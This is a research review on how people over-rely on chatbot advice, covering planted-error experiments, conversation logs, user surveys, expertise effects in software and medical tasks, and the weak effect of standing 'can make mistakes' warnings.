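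The researchers planted plausible errors in the chatbot's replies and instructed it to defend them. They gave it a wrong ranking for the quiz, 11 altered facts for the article, and 20 false details for the trip, such as incorrect admission prices. For the article and the trip, the over-reliance score was the share of planted errors that remained in the participant's final text. For the quiz, it was how much further participants' rankings were from an expert ranking with the chatbot than without it.

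A browser extension logged clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting and pauses. Liu and colleagues cut each log into overlapping stretches of 10 to 60 seconds, and a neural network compressed each stretch into a short list of numbers, so that similar sequences of actions got similar numbers. A clustering program sorted the stretches into 154 groups. The researchers kept the 54 groups whose over-reliance scores replicated in data set aside for testing. In 18 of these, the scores were clearly high or clearly low. The researchers read typical sequences from the groups alongside participants' accounts of their strategies, and described five patterns.

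| Behaviour | Task | With high over-reliance | With low over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Trip | Pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs | Pasted one to three times a minute, sometimes editing the text |
| Reading the task first | Article, trip | Not found | Read the task page closely at the start |
| Consulting the chatbot | Quiz | Went back to the chatbot for each item | Read its answer, then ranked the items alone |
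| Editing | Article | Scrolled quickly and moved large blocks of text | Changed particular words and phrases |
| Hesitating | Quiz | Paused, questioned the chatbot, then accepted its answer | Not found |

The hesitation pattern is the most surprising because doubt was associated with more over-reliance, though the pattern came from only nine people. One of them asked, "But there is no air on the moon?" Another described discussing a disagreement with the chatbot until "it convinced me". These people noticed a possible error but checked it with the same chatbot.

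The copying and editing patterns are less informative than they look. Anyone who pastes a whole paragraph also pastes its errors, so the over-reliance score rises almost automatically. The score also doesn't count correct information that people discarded, so someone who used little of the chatbot's text would score well whether or not they could spot its mistakes. Participants were also in a hurry, and they had been told to use the chatbot and warned that their pay might fall if they didn't take the work seriously. Frequent pasting under those conditions may reflect the deadline more than the cognitive surrender that Shaw and Nave describe.

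### How often people question real answers

In real conversations, researchers can see how users reply to a chatbot's answer but usually can't tell whether the answer was wrong. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 489,283 chatbot answers and the user messages that followed them, from two collections of real conversations. In about three quarters of these pairs, the answer contained something checkable and the user's reply engaged with it. A language model sorted those replies into accepting, checking (asking for a source, for example) and challenging (saying the answer was wrong). Users checked or challenged 28.7% of the answers.

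That figure could understate or overstate how often people check. A user who looked the matter up elsewhere and then continued the conversation would count as accepting the answer, and a user who read the answer and left would not count at all. The conversations may also be unrepresentative, because people chose to share them. One person reviewed a sample of the program's labels and agreed with about nine in ten of the "checking" or "challenging" labels, but nobody measured how many such replies the program missed.

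Users who had questioned the previous answer were 25.5 percentage points more likely to question the next one. Most of this gap arose because some conversations contained much more questioning than others. Within a single conversation, the estimated effect of having just questioned an answer ranged from about −3 to +8 points, depending on the method and on which conversations Biswas and Lin included. Doubting one answer therefore seems to make people little more watchful about the next. Similarly, Jones and colleagues' participants did not become warier of the assistant after resisting wrong advice. The two findings are only loosely comparable, because a real chatbot may have settled the user's doubt with a good reply.

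Heavy questioning was more common in some subjects. Among conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, Biswas and Lin identified the tenth in which users questioned the most answers. That group included 14.0% of the conversations about technical help and 5.2% of those about writing. This could be because users discover bad technical advice as soon as a program crashes, but get no such signal from a mediocre paragraph. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because the figure was 12.4% for people seeking information, who don't get that signal either.

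### What people say they do

Users describe themselves as more careful than these records suggest. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reports an online survey of 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. Among those who used chatbots, 38% said they always verified the output, 51% said they did so selectively, and 11% said they never did. Hallucinations (false but plausible statements from a language model) had left trust unchanged for 49% of these users, slightly lower for 20% and much lower for 31%.

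Ryser and colleagues conclude that users calibrate their trust to the situation, but their evidence mostly concerns the stakes. One respondent wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%". Checking more carefully makes sense when an error would be serious, but low stakes don't make a chatbot's answers more accurate. The survey could not measure whether people's trust matched how often the answers were right.

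Other surveys also report widespread checking. In *Alignment Debt* (2025), 84.6% of users said they compared AI output with outside sources. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 94.7% said they sometimes verified answers, and only 14 people said they always did. But in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), which logged users' behaviour, click and hover rates for chatbot references stayed below 25% on every system. For ChatGPT, they were about 12% and 22%. Users were still mostly satisfied with the answers.

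Part of this gap comes from how the surveys and logs measured checking. Someone who checks one answer in ten can truthfully say that they check some of the time, and someone who prefers to run a separate web search can check answers without ever clicking on a reference. The surveys and logs also covered different people doing different tasks.

Some of the gap is probably real. Ryser and colleagues found respondents who claimed to verify everything and then admitted to accepting the chatbot's summaries uncritically. A survey about errors also makes people think about errors. At least two respondents seem to have lost trust only when the questionnaire showed them an example of a hallucination, and their caution may fade once they are busy. Checking also takes time, and one user quoted in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) complained that "having to check the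 results seems to defeat the purpose of AI".

People's satisfaction, like their reports of checking, is a poor guide to whether they notice an unreliable assistant. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment in which people found searching with a language model more satisfying even when it led them to less accurate decisions.

### Why ordinary use teaches so little

Jones and colleagues' participants learned from feedback that was immediate, unambiguous and complete. Everyday feedback is rarely like that. People mostly ask chatbots about things they don't know, so they can't judge the answers themselves. Advice about diet or savings may take years to prove right or wrong. A job application might be rejected because the chatbot wrote a poor letter or because there was a better candidate. Later events won't settle most questions about history or a friend's motives.

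The feedback users do get is also biased. A respondent to Ryser and colleagues' survey explained, "I only verify them if the answers seem wrong or unclear to me". Someone who checks this way will catch obvious errors but miss plausible ones. They will probably count the missed errors as successes and so overrate the chatbot. Longer experience does not necessarily correct this. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), which surveyed people in three waves, suggests that their trust may have drifted towards over-reliance on AI for complex technical tasks, although the evidence is largely self-reported.

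Users would learn slowly even from honest and complete feedback. The experiments compared an assistant that was always right with one that was always wrong, a far bigger difference than users of real chatbots face. If one chatbot is right 90% of the time and another 80%, and a user learns the truth about ten answers from each, the better chatbot will make two or more mistakes about 26% of the time, and the worse one will make one or none about 38% of the time. Ten answers are therefore often too few to tell them apart. A user who learns the truth about only one answer in five would need to ask each chatbot 50 questions to learn the truth about ten. Training before use could supply this feedback faster, with questions whose answers are known, but what users learn may soon be out of date because chatbots are replaced. Jones and colleagues used GPT-5 in their fourth experiment because OpenAI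 had by then withdrawn GPT-4.5.

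## How novices differ from experienced and AI-trained users

Software is one subject where feedback arrives quickly. If a chatbot tells someone to click a menu option that doesn't exist, the instruction fails as soon as they look for it. A subject novice may still learn little from the failure, because they can't easily tell whether they or the chatbot made the mistake.

### Menu options that did not exist

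Khurana, Subramonyam and Chilana (2024), in *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong*, gave 16 people four tasks in PowerPoint and Excel, such as building an animated project timeline or running a linear regression on sales figures. Participants had help from two assistants based on GPT-4, a model OpenAI has long since replaced. Nine of the 16 used PowerPoint and Excel only occasionally, and none had asked a chatbot about tasks like these before.

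No participant finished a task. One asked how to make a shape move in a zigzag, and the assistant gave six steps, including picking "zigzag" from PowerPoint's list of motion paths, which had no such option. The participant searched for it and wondered why finding it was left entirely to them.

Ten people couldn't match the chatbot's wrong instructions to anything in the program and came away with a mistaken idea of how the program worked. Six suspected that the chatbot was describing a different version of the program. Only three recognised that a chatbot's statements can simply be false.

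A beginner who often fails to find things in Excel, and has rarely caught a chatbot inventing something, can reasonably suspect themselves first when an instruction doesn't work. An experienced user who knows the menu would suspect the chatbot. But Khurana and colleagues' study had no group of expert users, so it can't show how much better experts would have done.

Only one of the two assistants looked up relevant passages in the software's documentation before answering. After each message, it also suggested better wording for the request and showed a rewritten version that the user could send instead.

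| | Plain assistant | With documentation and prompt guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the assistant's instructions, PowerPoint | 37.5% | 64.4% |
| Accuracy of the assistant's instructions, Excel | 45% | 65.7% |
| Share of the task completed, PowerPoint | 35% | 45% |
| Share of the task completed, Excel | 40% | 55% |
| Accuracy of the participant's work, PowerPoint | 17.2% | 31.3% |

The instructions clearly improved. The participants' own results also look better, but with so few people those differences could be chance.

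The prompt guidance probably contributed little to these results, because only five people used it. Seven felt that they already knew how to write a prompt, and people who overrate their skill have little reason to read advice about it. The suggestions also appeared only after users pressed "send", when they were already waiting for an answer. The study can't isolate the effect of the guidance because the same assistant also had the documentation.

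Khurana and colleagues conclude that participants couldn't recognise the better assistant, but their figures on trust suggest that some could. For the PowerPoint tasks, 14 of the 16 participants trusted the assistant with the extra help, and 4 trusted the plain one. Trust did not differ reliably for the Excel tasks. Participants seem to have had no way to tell which of the better assistant's instructions were wrong, and its accuracy was still below two thirds.

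### What patients leave out

A PowerPoint user can at least see the result they want, but someone with a stomach ache may not know which details a doctor would need. A chatbot can then give an answer that is reasonable for what the person typed but wrong for them.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant imagined having the symptoms in one or two of ten written scenarios. They chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the best course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Three groups each consulted one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at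 home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

When the researchers gave the models the full text of the scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using the models, which works out to somewhat under half of cases.

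Some of the loss happened before the chatbot gave any advice. The models' replies to participants included a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of cases, apparently because people had not given enough information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out necessary information, and in nine of those 16 the user never added any more symptoms. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) describes a participant with a gallstones scenario who did not mention how severe the pain was, where it was or how often it came.

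Small differences in how users described their symptoms could greatly change the chatbot's advice. *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (Riddle, 2026) describes two participants who had the same scenario, a subarachnoid haemorrhage, which is a life-threatening bleed around the brain. One described "the worst headache I've ever had", and the chatbot sent that person to the emergency room. The other described similar symptoms without that phrase, and the chatbot advised resting at home.

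The rest of the loss happened after the chatbot had given the right answer. Relevant conditions appeared in about 69% of conversations but in at most 34.5% of final answers, so roughly half of the participants who had seen a relevant condition left it out. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants' final lists averaged 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so participants did barely better than they would have by picking at random from the chatbot's suggestions.

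Only part of this failure is over-reliance. People who leave out a relevant condition that the chatbot has named are under-relying on it. When a chatbot gives bad advice because the user omitted a symptom, communication between them failed first. A person who stays at home with a brain haemorrhage on a chatbot's advice does over-rely on it, but more suspicion would not have told them which detail of the headache to mention.

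The amount of over-reliance is unknown, because participants did not answer before consulting the chatbot, and Bean and colleagues do not separate the wrong conditions that the models suggested from those that participants thought of themselves. Participants had more opportunity to over-rely on the models when choosing what to do, because even when given the full scenario, the models recommended the best course of action only 56.3% of the time. Participants chose it about 43% of the time, with no reliable difference between the chatbot groups and the control group.

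Bean and colleagues also ran the test with GPT-4o in place of the participants, instructing it to play a patient without medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, much more often than real people using the same chatbots. So a conversation can lose less information than the real participants' conversations did, although the instruction can't really remove the medical knowledge GPT-4o gained in training.

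*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the difference between a tidy written case and what a patient types the "preformulation gap". Doctors close this gap by asking about symptoms that the patient would not have thought to mention. A chatbot could do the same, and The Star cites OpenAI data showing that ChatGPT now asks users for more details about six times as often as it used to. OpenAI also fairly objects that the experiment by Bean and colleagues used an old model, since they collected their data in 2024.

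Follow-up questions should help fill in the missing details, but they would not necessarily help people choose among the chatbot's suggestions. If better questions led chatbots to mention a relevant condition in 95% of conversations, and people still included it in their answers only about half the time, about 48% of people would name a relevant condition. That is roughly the same as the control group, which had no chatbot. Newer models could do better if they also suggested fewer wrong conditions.

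People with some medical knowledge seem to benefit much more from a chatbot. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those with a language model chose the correct leading diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without one. In one case, 85.3% of the students with the model got the diagnosis and nobody without it did. Students may be better than the public at knowing which findings to report and recognising a plausible diagnosis. But the cases differed from those in the public experiment, and the students' gains don't show how they would have responded to wrong advice.

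### Trainees and specialists given wrong advice

Two experiments on breast imaging compared less experienced doctors with more experienced ones when the advice was wrong. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, tested only 20 trainee radiologists. Ten were in their first three years of training, and the other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a rotation in breast radiology.

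Each resident read 15 invented cases, which ChatGPT had written and two radiologists had checked. Each case was a written report of what a scan showed, without images, and came with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer and a short interpretation. Every case had two versions, one with a sensible estimate and one with an estimate that was off by 33 to 80 percentage points, and each resident saw only one of them. The residents graded the finding on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast finding looks, and recommended a next step, such as a biopsy or another scan.

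The other experiment is older and did not use a language model. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the study, in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

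The table shows how often doctors recommended the right next step in the written cases and gave the right grade to the mammograms.

| Material | Doctors | Right advice | Wrong advice | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written cases | Residents, years 1–3 | 77.3% | 45.3% | 32.0 |
| Written cases | Residents, years 4–5 | 90.7% | 89.3% | 1.4 |
| Mammograms | Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
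| Mammograms | Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Mammograms | Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

When the AI's suggestion was right, all three groups read mammograms correctly about 80% of the time. Experience made a noticeable difference only when the suggestion was wrong. A hospital that tested such a system on cases the AI handles well might therefore conclude that beginners using it are as accurate as specialists.

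The early-stage residents' errors were worst where they would do most harm. When the patient had cancer, these residents recommended the right next step 48% of the time if the AI put the risk too low, compared with 92% if its estimate was sensible. The advanced residents recommended it 96% of the time with a misleading estimate and 88% with a sensible one. This difference is probably due to chance, because each figure is based on about 25 judgements.

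Advanced residents were much better than early-stage residents at telling the AI's right estimates from its wrong ones. On a five-point scale, their median confidence in an estimate was 5 when it was right and 1 when it was wrong, compared with 4 and 3 for early-stage residents. They weren't simply more suspicious of the AI, since they also trusted its right estimates more.

It is less clear why the advanced residents lost almost no accuracy when the very experienced radiologists lost 37 points. One likely reason is the material. The residents' written cases described the finding, so anyone who knew what the description implied could see that a 10% risk of cancer didn't fit. A mammogram has to be interpreted first, and a suggested grade can influence what a radiologist sees in it. The radiologists also saw ten correct suggestions in a row at the start, while the residents received misleading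 estimates for about half of their cases and could have become wary early on. That would fit the experiments by Jones and colleagues only loosely, because students there needed feedback to learn that an assistant was unreliable, though specialists can supply some of that feedback themselves.

Neither set of figures shows how the doctors would have done without AI. The 32-point difference for early-stage residents combines the help from right estimates with the harm from wrong ones, and these effects could be quite different in size. These residents also found the cases hard even with a sensible estimate, giving the right BI-RADS grade in only 44% of cancer cases.

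Sánchez describes another experiment, this one with an unaided comparison. Ten breast-screening readers in the National Health Service read 60 mammography examinations with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI had failed to mark, readers caught a median of 71% without AI and 39% with it. So wrong advice, here a missing prompt, can make even specialists perform well below their unaided level. The researchers had chosen an unusually large number of cases that the AI got wrong, so this doesn't mean that AI makes screening worse overall. In a much larger Swedish trial, screening with AI support found more cancers than standard reading by two radiologists.

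The film and puzzle experiments could not settle whether people defer to machines more than to other people. In one experiment covered by the review, the same incorrect advice lowered doctors' diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount whether researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. For doctors, at least, much of what looks like over-reliance on AI may be a general difficulty in judging advice from any credible source.

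### Doctors who had taken an AI course

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Their medical knowledge and training ought to make them among the hardest people to mislead. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), who described the trial plan in *Trust or Verify?*, wanted to measure how far these doctors would still show automation bias.

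In the summer of 2025, each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, and could use their ordinary reference sources. Half of the doctors got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three doctors who didn't know which group each participant was in then graded the participants' possible diagnoses, the evidence they gave for and against each, and their proposed next steps.

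| | Error-free advice | Advice with errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation because they include the three cases without errors. If both groups did equally well on those three, the inserted errors lowered the reasoning score by about 28 points and the rate of correct diagnoses by about 37 points in the cases that contained them. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so some doctors never saw the errors. The loss was probably larger among those who did.

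The trial shows that doctors can complete a 20-hour AI course and still be misled, but not whether the course made them any harder to mislead. Everyone in the trial had taken the course, and the two groups differed only in whether their advice contained errors. Untrained doctors might have lost 20 points on the affected cases, or 60. As Sánchez points out, the training's effect can't be estimated without an untrained group.

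In an earlier trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 doctors in Pakistan who also had AI training worked on up to six cases in 75 minutes. Those with access to a language model scored 71.4%, and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%. Since both groups had the training, the result shows the value of the language model to trained doctors, but the trial did not test how untrained doctors would have used it. The result therefore does not establish the critical need for AI education that the paper infers from it.

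A trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez also reviews, tested fifty doctors without giving them a course of this kind. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a gain of 2 points, while the trained doctors in Pakistan gained 27.5 points after adjustment. Comparing the two trials can't show how much the training helped, because the doctors and cases were different, and Goh's doctors had much less room to improve, since they already scored 74% on their own.

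The two Pakistani trials suggest that even badly flawed advice can be much better than none, if their cases were about equally hard. Doctors given language model advice with errors in half of the cases scored 73.3%, compared with 42.6% for doctors who had no language model in the earlier trial. Equal difficulty is a big assumption, though, and a higher average would not help a patient whose case was one of the three with an error.

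### Why being receptive to AI is not over-reliance

Most people who use chatbots have taken no such course. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater Receptivity Toward Artificial Intelligence*, found that people who know less about AI tend to be more receptive to it. Greater receptivity does not necessarily mean that AI novices also over-rely on it more.

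Receptivity to AI is a readiness to use it and, like trust, does not necessarily determine what someone does with a particular answer. For example, someone can be eager to ask a chatbot for a diagnosis and still check the answer with a pharmacist.

Receptivity could still lead to more harm because receptive people ask more questions. Suppose a chatbot is wrong 20% of the time. A keen user who asks 50 questions a month and accepts 40% of the wrong answers will accept four. A reluctant user who asks ten questions and accepts 80% of the wrong answers will accept fewer than two. The keen user rejects a much larger share of the errors but still acts on more of them. The keen user also gets more right answers, which a study of receptivity would not count either.

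An experiment on AI literacy and over-reliance would have to show the same mix of right and wrong answers to people with different levels of AI literacy, to separate how willing they are to take advice from how well they judge it.

### Which knowledge protects, and how much

The evidence that experience protects against over-reliance is strongest for knowledge of the subject. In the breast-imaging simulation, an advanced resident's odds of accepting a wrong estimate were about a tenth of an early-stage resident's (95% confidence interval 0.03 to about 0.3). Among radiologists reading mammograms, the protection was much weaker, and the most experienced still lost about three fifths as much accuracy to wrong suggestions as the least experienced. The size of the benefit evidently depends a lot on the task, and neither figure comes from an ordinary conversation with a chatbot.

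A little knowledge of a subject may not protect people from wrong advice. Jones and colleagues' students were no harder to persuade on topics they considered themselves good at, perhaps because the questions were hard enough that even students who felt knowledgeable might not know the answer. The advanced residents could usually work out the right answer themselves, so they had reason to doubt a wrong estimate. This ability to work out the answer would also explain why knowing the subject protects people on some questions and not others. Experts are also novices outside their own field, as when a radiologist asks about a tax return.

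Subject knowledge also helps people ask better questions. A nurse who asks a chatbot about a headache will probably mention that it came on suddenly, and an experienced Excel user will know what to call the chart they want. In the experiment with software, 11 of the 16 participants struggled because they didn't know the program's vocabulary, and one said they had used words like "flip" and "move" without knowing whether these were right. Better questions lead to better answers, so experts may encounter fewer errors. The experiments with planted errors don't measure this advantage, because the researchers decide how often the advice is wrong.

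Experts can also go wrong by ignoring good advice. GPT-4 working alone scored a median of 92% on Goh's cases, 16 points more than the doctors who had access to it. Goh and colleagues suggest several possible explanations, including that doctors dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but did not test these explanations. The advanced radiology residents showed no sign of this problem, since they trusted correct estimates more than the beginners did. If an experiment gave experts only wrong advice, those who reject all advice would appear to be good at judging it.

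None of these experiments could assign expertise at random. Advanced residents differ from beginners in knowledge, but also in age, in how used they are to disagreeing with a colleague, and in how long they have persisted with radiology. With ten people in each group, one or two unusually credulous beginners could also have shifted the result. Almost all the evidence comparing levels of expertise comes from medicine, so it is unclear whether lawyers or accountants would resist errors in their own fields to the same degree.

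Expertise may also fade if people use AI regularly. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who performed colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera. Before their clinics introduced AI, the doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found adenomas in 22.4% of examinations when working without the AI. The study only compared two periods, so a change in the patients or the season could account for the drop. If the doctors did lose skill, regular use of AI could gradually weaken the knowledge that helps people notice its mistakes.

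There is no comparable estimate of how much knowledge of AI protects users. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), a pilot exercise that gave second-year medical students a lecture on AI's limitations and chatbot-assisted cases, also describes research on automation bias at that stage of training as limited.

A trial of AI training would need at least four groups, with trained and untrained people each receiving either sound or flawed advice. If training improves judgement, trained people should lose less accuracy than untrained people when the advice is flawed, and gain as much when it is sound. If they lose less from flawed advice but also gain less from sound advice, the training has mainly taught them to use the chatbot less.

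## The line that says the chatbot can make mistakes

Most chatbot users get a standing warning instead of training. The best-tested version reads, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) copied that wording from ChatGPT as it then appeared. OpenAI's current help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* gives nearly the same advice, "Please check important information."

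The providers' help pages give details that the short line under the chat leaves out. OpenAI's page lists typical errors, such as invented quotations and studies, wrong dates, and overconfident answers to ambiguous questions. OpenAI's *A family guide to help teens use AI responsibly* adds that errors are more likely when a question is ambiguous, the details are very complex or specific, or the answer depends on recent information. In *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses*, Anthropic tells users of its chatbot, Claude, not to treat it as their only source of truth and to scrutinise high-stakes advice. Someone who had read these pages would have some idea which answers to check first.

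A line that is the same under every answer can't show which answers are wrong. It might only make people accept fewer answers, both right and wrong, or it might lead them to check more answers, which could expose some of the errors.

### A trial with medical students

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested the warning on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three written cases and chose between two diagnoses for each. The cases were deliberately ambiguous, with typical signs of both diagnoses. After answering, the student received feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, explaining why the other diagnosis was correct, and could then change the answer. The researchers randomly assigned some students to see the warning displayed prominently with the feedback and the others to see the feedback alone.

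Students changed 15.9% of their diagnoses with the warning and 15.3% without it. The estimated odds of a change were 9% higher with the warning (odds ratio 1.09, 95% confidence interval 0.46 to 2.59). From a baseline of 15.3%, that interval corresponds to students changing between about 8% and 32% of their diagnoses. The warning could have roughly halved or doubled the number of changes, so "fail" in the paper's title is too strong.

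A trial of this size would easily miss a modest benefit from a warning. Suppose people normally accept 80% of wrong answers and the line lowers this to 75%. If each person judged one answer, an experiment would need about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An effect that small could still be worth having, because the line takes almost no effort to display.

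Because the cases were ambiguous, the trial also measured only how readily students took advice, not how often they accepted errors. Both diagnoses were defensible, so a student could follow the advice without being misled, or reject it without avoiding a mistake. Even if the warning had halved the number of changes, that would not have shown whether students had become better at judging the advice.

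### Whether trust was already too low to fall

Kıyak and colleagues think the warning had no effect because the students already gave ChatGPT so little credence that a warning couldn't lower it further. They call this a behavioural floor. Their main evidence is the weight of advice, which averaged 0.15, compared with 0.30 in an earlier meta-analysis of advice research.

That comparison is weaker than it looks. Weight of advice suits numerical estimates, but with only two possible diagnoses, a student either switches (a weight of 1) or doesn't (a weight of 0). The average is therefore the share of diagnoses that changed. The reported standard deviation of 0.36 is what a mix of ones and zeros with this average would have.

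A student could give the advice considerable weight and still not switch. For example, if she is 80% sure of her diagnosis and the feedback moves her 30% of the way towards being certain of the alternative, she is still 56% sure of her original answer. She would keep it and count as having ignored ChatGPT completely, even though her confidence had dropped by 24 percentage points.

The students had also committed to a diagnosis before they saw the feedback, which makes people less likely to change their answer. Since the cases supported both diagnoses, an argument for the other diagnosis gave them only a weak reason to switch. They might have resisted a professor's advice just as often. The two groups differed only in whether they saw the warning, so the trial can't separate distrust of ChatGPT from reluctance to change an answer.

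Other evidence on medical students is mixed. In a survey of healthcare students in Saudi Arabia, *Awareness, attitudes, and utilization of large language models among healthcare students*, 75% acknowledged that language models may produce incorrect information, and 72% said they would not trust it blindly. But people can reject blind trust and still accept most of what they read. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that misleading AI explanations significantly lowered diagnostic accuracy, while correct explanations did not significantly improve it. If the students had already dismissed AI as a source, the misleading explanations should not have lowered their accuracy. The same reasoning applies to the AI-trained doctors who were misled by flawed ChatGPT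 recommendations.

A simpler explanation is that the warning gave the students no new information. Most had probably heard that ChatGPT makes mistakes, and those who used it would have seen the line many times. If so, the group without a warning knew almost as much as the group with one.

The two explanations make different predictions about novices who start with high trust. If the students' trust was already about as low as it could go, the line might work well on these more trusting novices. If the line only tells people what they already know, it should do little for these novices either. The experiments by Jones and colleagues give some support to the second prediction, because participants who got no feedback kept following an assistant that was always wrong, despite a general caution in their instructions. But everyone received that caution, so it may have had some effect that the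 experiments couldn't detect.

### Discrediting AI as a source

Spearing and colleagues tested ChatGPT's line on people whose trust had room to fall. In their first experiment, most of the 603 American adults read a one-sided article in favor of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and high earners eventually benefit everyone. ChatGPT had written most of the article, and the byline named either ChatGPT or a human author, "Alex Kennedy". A control group read a harmless article about a retired radio host.

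Some of the people who saw ChatGPT's byline also read one of three other texts. Some read ChatGPT's own line saying it can make mistakes, placed after the article. Others read a passage before the article, either 174 words explaining that AI systems reproduce human biases and can make false claims, or 169 words praising AI. After a one-minute word puzzle, everyone rated their agreement with seven statements about trickle-down economics and eight about trust in AI, from 0 to 10.

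The critical passage lowered trust in AI, so these readers' trust was not already too low to fall. ChatGPT's line had no significant effect on trust (p = 0.109). However, a Bayesian analysis, which compares how well the data fit "no effect" and "some effect", favoured "no effect" by only 1.57 to 1. The evidence was stronger, at 5.78 to 1, that the line did not change readers' agreement with the article's argument.

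The researchers then ran a similar experiment with 620 people and a new article, which included invented experts and statistics. They lengthened the critical passage to 301 words and, after the article, added a 77-word fact-check stating that much of the evidence was incorrect and describing the main criticisms of the theory.

The table shows how much more each group agreed with trickle-down economics than the control group did, in standard deviations. The figures are rough calculations from the published test statistics, assuming groups of equal size.

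| What people saw with the misleading article | Opening experiment | Follow-up experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Human byline only | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| ChatGPT byline only | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| ChatGPT byline and ChatGPT's line | 0.58 | – |
| ChatGPT byline and critical passage | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| ChatGPT byline and fact-check | – | 0.48 |
| ChatGPT byline, critical passage and fact-check | – | 0.20 |

The AI-written article influenced people who saw ChatGPT's line about nine tenths as much as people who didn't, and that small difference could easily be due to chance. In the opening experiment, the critical passage lowered people's trust in AI generally, but it was no better than ChatGPT's line at reducing their belief in what an AI had written.

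The follow-up results are less clear. The critical passage again lowered trust, and the article's influence fell by about 30%, but this reduction just missed statistical significance (p = 0.071). The fact-check reduced the influence significantly, by about 43%, but the difference between the two reductions could also be due to chance. A longer attack on the source may therefore have helped somewhat. With both texts, the remaining influence was too small to distinguish from zero.

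A chatbot provider can't copy the fact-check, because that would require knowing that a particular answer is wrong, and a provider that knew this could correct the answer instead.

Spearing and colleagues suggest that the critical passage made readers suspicious, but that they didn't know enough economics to find the article's flaws. For instance, the article claimed that a Professor Michael Roberts had shown a 30% rise in innovation and patent filings. The critical passage had warned that AI tools invent experts and statistics, but readers would have to look for the professor to see anything wrong with this claim. The researchers think that discrediting a source may work best for people with moderate knowledge, who can find objections once prompted to look. Complete novices can't find them, and experts may reject the claim without a warning. The experiments did not test this idea, but if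 it is right, the people who most need a warning would benefit little from it.

Spearing and colleagues acknowledge that these experiments did not test how warnings affect belief in accurate AI text, because all the AI articles argued a misleading case. A longer warning that worked might have made people doubt everything. Participants also read articles on a political question instead of asking a chatbot for help, and some will have agreed or disagreed with the tax statements for reasons unrelated to the article.

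### From doubt to checking

In Blanchard and colleagues' terms, the critical passage increased skepticism without reliably reducing reliance. The students' trial may show a weaker version of the same pattern. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those who saw the warning explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of those who didn't (p = 0.059). If that difference is real, the warning led some students to think harder about the advice, though they didn't take it any less often.

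The line asks people to check the chatbot's answers, but neither the students' changed diagnoses nor the readers' agreement ratings show whether it led anyone to do so. Blanchard and colleagues also distinguish trying to check an answer from succeeding. For example, a patient may find a reliable website but misunderstand it.

There is little evidence on whether warnings encourage people to check a chatbot's advice. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people whether they would seek a second opinion on medical advice given with or without a disclaimer, and found no consistent pattern. However, those disclaimers were inside the replies and varied in wording.

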